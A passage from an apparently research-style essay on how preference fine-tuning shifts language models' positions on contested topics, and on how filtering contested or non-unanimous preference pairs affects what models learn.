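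These findings can be reconciled with *Value Drifts*. OLMo 3 7B was almost evenly split between the two brands before DPO, at 52%, and the rise to 76% roughly tripled the odds. The same change in odds would raise a position with a 2% share to less than 6%, which Bhatia and colleagues would have recorded as almost no drift. Preference data without a value gap may therefore have a weak effect that is noticeable only where the model was undecided. Where fine-tuning has made a model firmly neutral on a question, moving it takes preference pairs containing arguments about that question.

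### What a filter on contested pairs removes

Developers often leave those pairs out. The instructions for Community Alignment's ready-made prompts excluded politics, and the annotators of Skywork-Reward-V2 discarded pairs they couldn't decide on.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers about immigration. In 900 pairs, both answers take the same position. In the other 100, one answer supports immigration and the other opposes it, and raters prefer the supportive answer in 70 of them and the opposing answer in 30. If a developer drops those 100 pairs as too controversial, 90% of the data remains, but none of it shows which position the raters preferred.

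If a developer removes contested preference pairs to avoid taking sides, the model will still have a position on immigration. If it was fine-tuned on WildChat, it will tend towards GPT-3.5's neutrality. Its position may also shift as a side effect of preferences about something else, as support for climate action apparently did with UltraFeedback. Removing the pairs therefore gives up one way of steering the model and doesn't ensure that its position stays the same.

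Filtering by agreement differs from filtering by topic because it exaggerates the majority's preference. Imagine that three raters judge each pair, that 70% of all raters favour the supportive answer, and that the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. All three raters will choose the supportive answer in 34.3% of pairs (0.7³) and the opposing one in 2.7% (0.3³). The filter therefore keeps 37% of the pairs, and these can still change the model's position. But the supportive answer wins in 93% of them, so the model trains on a more one-sided split than the 70/30 among raters.

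Dropping examples may not work even when a developer only wants to remove an unwanted trait. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts, and the fine-tuned model picked up a habit of doubting that the year was 2026. In the training data, 734 of the answers mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect on the habit, but keeping them and substituting answers from other models removed it. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to preference pairs. If it does, a developer who dislikes what a set of contested pairs teaches would do better to keep the prompts and collect new answers, so that the model learns something in place of the old position.
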